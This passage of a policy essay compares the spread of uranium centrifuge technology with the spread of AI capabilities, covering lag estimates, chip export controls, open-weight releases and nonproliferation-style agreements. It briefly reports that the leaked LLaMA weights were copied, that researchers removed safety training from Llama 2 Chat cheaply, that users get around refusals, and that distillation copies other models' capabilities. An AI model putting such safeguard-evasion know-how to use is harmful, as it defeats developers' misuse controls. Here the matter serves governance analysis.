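About thirty years passed between Khan's theft and North Korea's production plant, and going from drawings to a plant took four to twenty years. By Kemp's count, teams that developed a simpler machine, mostly from Zippe's published reports, took about two years. A writer can therefore make the spread of AI look unprecedented by comparing it with the thirty-year figure, or avoid that impression by using the two-year one.

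Thirty years is the worst choice of baseline because much of that time went on waiting for a seller and a buyer, and some governments turned Khan's network down. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), Khan's associate Gotthard Lerch tried to sell centrifuge designs to South Africa in 1989, but the government thought the price was too high. When a company posts a model's weights online for free, nobody has to wait for a seller or negotiate a price.

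This willingness to share explains a good part of the difference in speed. Urenco sold enriched uranium and had good reason to keep its centrifuges to itself. AI companies have a commercial interest in making their models widely available, as Horowitz and Kahn point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). There are also many more AI companies than there were centrifuge makers. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) counts 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and only two built by governments. If a dozen competing firms had made centrifuges in 1975, and some had given away the plans as advertising, the machines would surely have spread faster, even if maraging steel had been just as expensive.

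The two-year figure gives the fairest comparison, because the owners of Zippe's reports published them deliberately, as developers of open-weight models do with their weights. A competent team still needed about two years of work after the reports came out, whereas a competent team with rented chips can probably run a model within days of its weights being released. The months that analysts measure pass before that release, while another developer catches up with the best closed model and decides to publish.

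Horowitz and Kahn point out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even an old, crude weapon changes how other governments treat that country. The value of AI, by contrast, rises gradually with performance. Analysts can therefore time a centrifuge programme until it has produced 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, but AI has no such natural endpoint, so they have to choose one, such as a given success rate at building software exploits.

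### What slowed the centrifuge

Materials and procurement were only part of what set the pace. Controls on parts probably delayed Pakistan and Iran by only a year or two each, and Iran, Iraq and Libya were all short of experienced people.

If the centrifuge spread slowly mainly because skill was scarce, rather than because steel was hard to buy, the ease of copying software is much weaker evidence that AI will spread faster. Someone who receives a copied file may not be able to use it. Montgomery expects AI to meet much the same barriers as the centrifuge when governments try to use it to build weapons.

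Allison and Herzog (2025) disagree in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They argue that commercial AI is already so widespread that most governments can find people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. Libya had no such pool of hobbyists to draw on for its centrifuge programme. They also think that AI may soon supply some of the tacit knowledge that nuclear programmes have lacked.

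If they are right, the centrifuge baseline is going out of date, because a country in Libya's position could now ask an AI model why its rotors keep crashing. There is still little evidence for this. Allison and Herzog simulate a race between technologies that help a country build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it, but they chose the starting values themselves and don't offer the result as a prediction. Iran's technicians could certainly have learned from a model to wear gloves, but it is less clear that a model could have replaced Stemmler, who diagnosed Iraq's vacuum fault by ear.

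### Training a model and running one

Distinguishing between training an AI model and running it makes the comparison clearer. Training produces the model's weights, and running the model uses them to answer questions or carry out tasks.

| Obstacle for a centrifuge programme | Counterpart in training a model | Counterpart in running a copied one |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete drawings | Methods that companies only partly publish | None, since the weights are complete |
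| Rotor materials and machine tools | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | A few servers, or one graphics card for a small model |
| Workshop skill | Laboratories' know-how | Ordinary software engineering |
| Smuggling parts | Smuggling or renting chips, or learning from another model's outputs | Downloading or stealing a file |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al.) suggests an analogy in which chips are the centrifuges, a data centre is the enrichment plant and the trained model is the enriched uranium. This is a better match for model weights than Khan's drawings, although weights and drawings are both information that a thief can carry home. On this view, someone who copies the weights gets the product without building the plant. Unlike uranium, weights can be copied any number of times, and each copy works exactly as well as the original, which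 the owner still has.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Once weights are public, safeguards built into the model give little protection. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed most of the safety training from a later Meta model, Llama 2 Chat, with one chip and $200.

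The closest counterpart to Khan's drawings is a description of how to train a model, covering its structure, the choice of data, and the many adjustments that keep a long training run from failing. Companies publish some of this and keep the rest secret. Someone who has only the description still has to train the model, much as Pakistan in 1976 had the drawings but still had to build the plant.

How large is that plant? Sastry and colleagues discuss an American rule of 2023 that applied to training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They take the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 990 trillion operations a second and assume that a training run achieves 30 percent of it. The chips needed to finish in three months, or 7.9 million seconds, are then

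10²⁶ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 7.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 43,000

Running a large model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, fills about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 13 of them can hold the model, and two eight-chip servers would have memory to spare. A country therefore needs less equipment to run a large model than a university laboratory might have, while training one requires something on the scale of Khan's order for Libya.

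But those two servers run only one copy of the model. A government that wants thousands of copies working at once, or a hacker who lets the model try each task for hours, needs many more chips. A shortage of chips therefore limits how much a new owner can do with a model for some time after acquiring it. The centrifuge programmes had a similar gap between a first working cascade and a production plant, but a government can close the gap in AI by renting chips.

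Know-how is harder to compare. Unlike centrifuge drawings, a model's weights contain most of what the developer's engineers learned, in a form that works without anyone understanding it. Running a model well takes some skill, but many companies have it. Training a frontier model requires judgement about which experiments to try and which data to use, and engineers learn this mostly by working with people who have done it.

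Yet Chinese developers have repeatedly trained models that match American ones within months. This shows that know-how is no great barrier to companies with hundreds of good engineers and a great deal of money, but it is little evidence about countries in Libya's position. The followers that analysts have measured would all fall in class X of the 1964 forecast.

Weaker countries still benefit, because the strong followers release their model weights. Once Moonshot or Z.ai releases a model with a new capability, anyone with a few servers can use it. Pakistan's mastery of the P-1 centrifuge, by contrast, brought Libya no closer to having its own plant until Khan chose to sell, and not much closer afterwards. This difference matters more to the argument than any physical difference between centrifuges and chips.

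### Chip controls as the counterpart to export controls

Whether anybody can slow the training of new models depends mostly on chips. Sastry and colleagues think chips are a promising input to control because they are physical, countable and hard to make, and large clusters of them are easy to detect. In some respects chips look easier to control than centrifuge parts. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, while a single company carries out some steps in making advanced chips. The controls can also leave most of the electronics industry alone, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were data-centre AI chips. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material.

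Horowitz and Kahn reply that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. They accept that a few firms dominate chipmaking. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and Nvidia leads in design. But they expect China to catch up eventually, and they point to large-scale smuggling in the meantime. They see the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if outsiders can't get the goods elsewhere. Chip controls therefore gain time, and the main question is how to use it.

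The two positions are closer than they sound. Sastry and colleagues themselves write that controls on computing may affect when a capability becomes available rather than whether it does, and they warn that refusing to sell chips gives China a stronger reason to make its own. The two sides still disagree about how long the delay would last and whether it justifies the trouble of imposing controls.

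Evidence from 2026 suggests that China does have a shortage of chips, but that the shortage has only a small effect on the lag. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more power for the same work.

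A rough calculation shows how large a lag one might expect from such a shortage. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement in algorithms at about sixfold a year, meaning that the computing needed for a given result falls to a sixth. If a developer had 7 percent of the leader's computing power and was equal in everything else, it would have to wait for

ln(1 ÷ 0.07) ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.5 years

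before it could train the same model in the same time. Chinese models have lagged by about two to eight months. Something must be making up for the missing chips, or else the biggest sites are a poor guide to what a single training run needs.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Companies evidently use much of their computing power for experiments and for serving customers. The American rule of 2023, which used the 10²⁶ threshold to catch only the very largest training runs, would therefore have missed some of the best models of 2026. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has never had to deal with the amount of uranium needed for a bomb falling to a sixth within a year.

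Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. Sastry and colleagues list smuggling, renting computing power abroad and using larger numbers of weaker chips. A smuggled chip is a better purchase than Iran's black-market bellows, because a genuine Nvidia chip works once installed. But training frontier models takes tens of thousands of chips, and the buyer must buy them again when the next generation comes out.

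Developers can also learn from a competitor's model without access to its weights, by training their own model on its answers to a large number of questions. This method is called distillation, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using it in January 2025. The developer still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, and the competitor can block accounts that ask suspiciously many questions. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the catching up is due to distillation. It has no counterpart in the spread of centrifuges, because buying enriched fuel did not help a country learn to enrich uranium.

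China's own chips are also improving. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling a substantial share of the live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). This does not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training models, because handling live traffic only involves running them.

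On this evidence, chip controls probably lengthen the lag in training by months but barely slow the spread of a model once its weights are public. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up or gone ahead, so the small lag does not prove that the controls have failed. The controls may also limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run, which benchmark scores don't measure.

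### Sharing the benefits without the danger

Finally, Klyman and Piliero think nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use that AI lacks. Under arrangements with the United States, nearly 50 countries receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. But the same AI model that helps chemists find new drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The Khan affair complicates the nuclear half of this contrast, because Khan stole his designs from a civilian fuel project whose machines could also make weapons-grade uranium. The distinction that has held in practice is between countries that buy the fuel and countries that own the centrifuges.

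AI has a similar distinction between using a model over the internet and having its weights. A company that keeps the weights can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. These controls are weaker than those on enrichment, because clever users can get around the refusals and some of the capability can be copied by training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Customers still get most of the benefits. But the controls no longer protect anyone once somebody else publishes a model with the same dangerous capability.

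*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. The frontier gets more expensive every year, so governments can keep track of the few companies that can afford it. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year after somebody first achieves it. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors who began by watching enrichment plants would end up watching anybody with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

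Suppose several governments agree to give the world access to AI services but to withhold one dangerous capability, say the building of exploits. The agreement stops being effective when anyone can download a model that has the capability. If the lag is L months from the first such model to the first downloadable one, and the governments need s months from the same starting date to set up the agreement, it is effective for

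E = L − s months, or not at all if s is larger than L

Nuclear history gives some plausible values for s. The gentlemen's agreement on centrifuge secrecy took about seven months to arrange, and the Treaty of Almelo took about sixteen months just to get from signature to entry into force. North Korea most likely took ten years to get from Khan's designs to a plant, whereas eight months is at the long end of the estimates for AI.

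| Time needed to set up the agreement | Effective time if the lag is ten years | Effective time if the lag is eight months |
|---|---|---|
| None, because it already exists | 120 months | 8 months |
| 7 months, as for the secrecy agreement | 113 months | 1 month |
| 16 months, as for the Treaty of Almelo | 104 months | None; it comes 8 months too late |

With a lag of ten years, diplomats can take more than a year to settle the details of an agreement and lose little. With a lag of eight months, almost all of the difficulty is in setting up the agreement in time. With a lag of five months, the estimate for exploits, even the informal secrecy agreement would have come two months late.

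So an agreement of this kind is worth having only if it is in place before the capability exists. Under a permanent agreement, each new dangerous capability could be withheld for up to eight months, minus the time testers need to recognise it. If testers needed two months, six would be left.

After Khan's theft, Pakistan still needed years to build a plant, whereas stealing a model's weights and publishing them would end the lag at once. If the chance of this is 1 percent a month, an eight-month lag shrinks on average to about 7.7 months, which hardly matters. If governments somehow stretched the lag to ten years, the same risk would cut the average from 120 months to about 70. Keeping the weights secure would therefore matter more as controls on chips and publication lengthened the lag.

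Governments could lengthen the lag by persuading the companies that publish the strongest models to wait, but only to a limited extent. Even without any Chinese open-weight models, the lag in early December 2026 would have been under six months. Keeping a capability out of reach for years would require stopping every capable developer from publishing, including those in countries that hadn't signed the agreement.

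In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limiting the spread of AI capability would require licences for new models and restrictions on open weights, and that governments would keep needing more powers as training got cheaper. Nuclear nonproliferation was also expensive, but it had a physical bottleneck that nobody had to rebuild every few years. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short delays can help defenders prepare, but they would put most of the effort into making society more resilient.

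Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly recommend reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. Their reasons are that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Toner calls the months before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She would lengthen it by delaying open releases a little and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. In the worked example, a forecast made seven months ahead would save as much time as an agreement that took no time to set up. She admits that the buffer may be too short. Eight months is enough to fix many known flaws in widely used software, but hospitals and small water companies often take longer to install the fixes.

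The prospects are better where an attack needs physical work. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a model can explain how to grow a pathogen, but the attacker still has to buy materials, get equipment and learn to handle both. The same obstacles delayed Iran and Libya. Attackers may overcome them sooner if AI becomes good at teaching practical skills, but governments can still strengthen them after the weights are public, for example by requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen orders.
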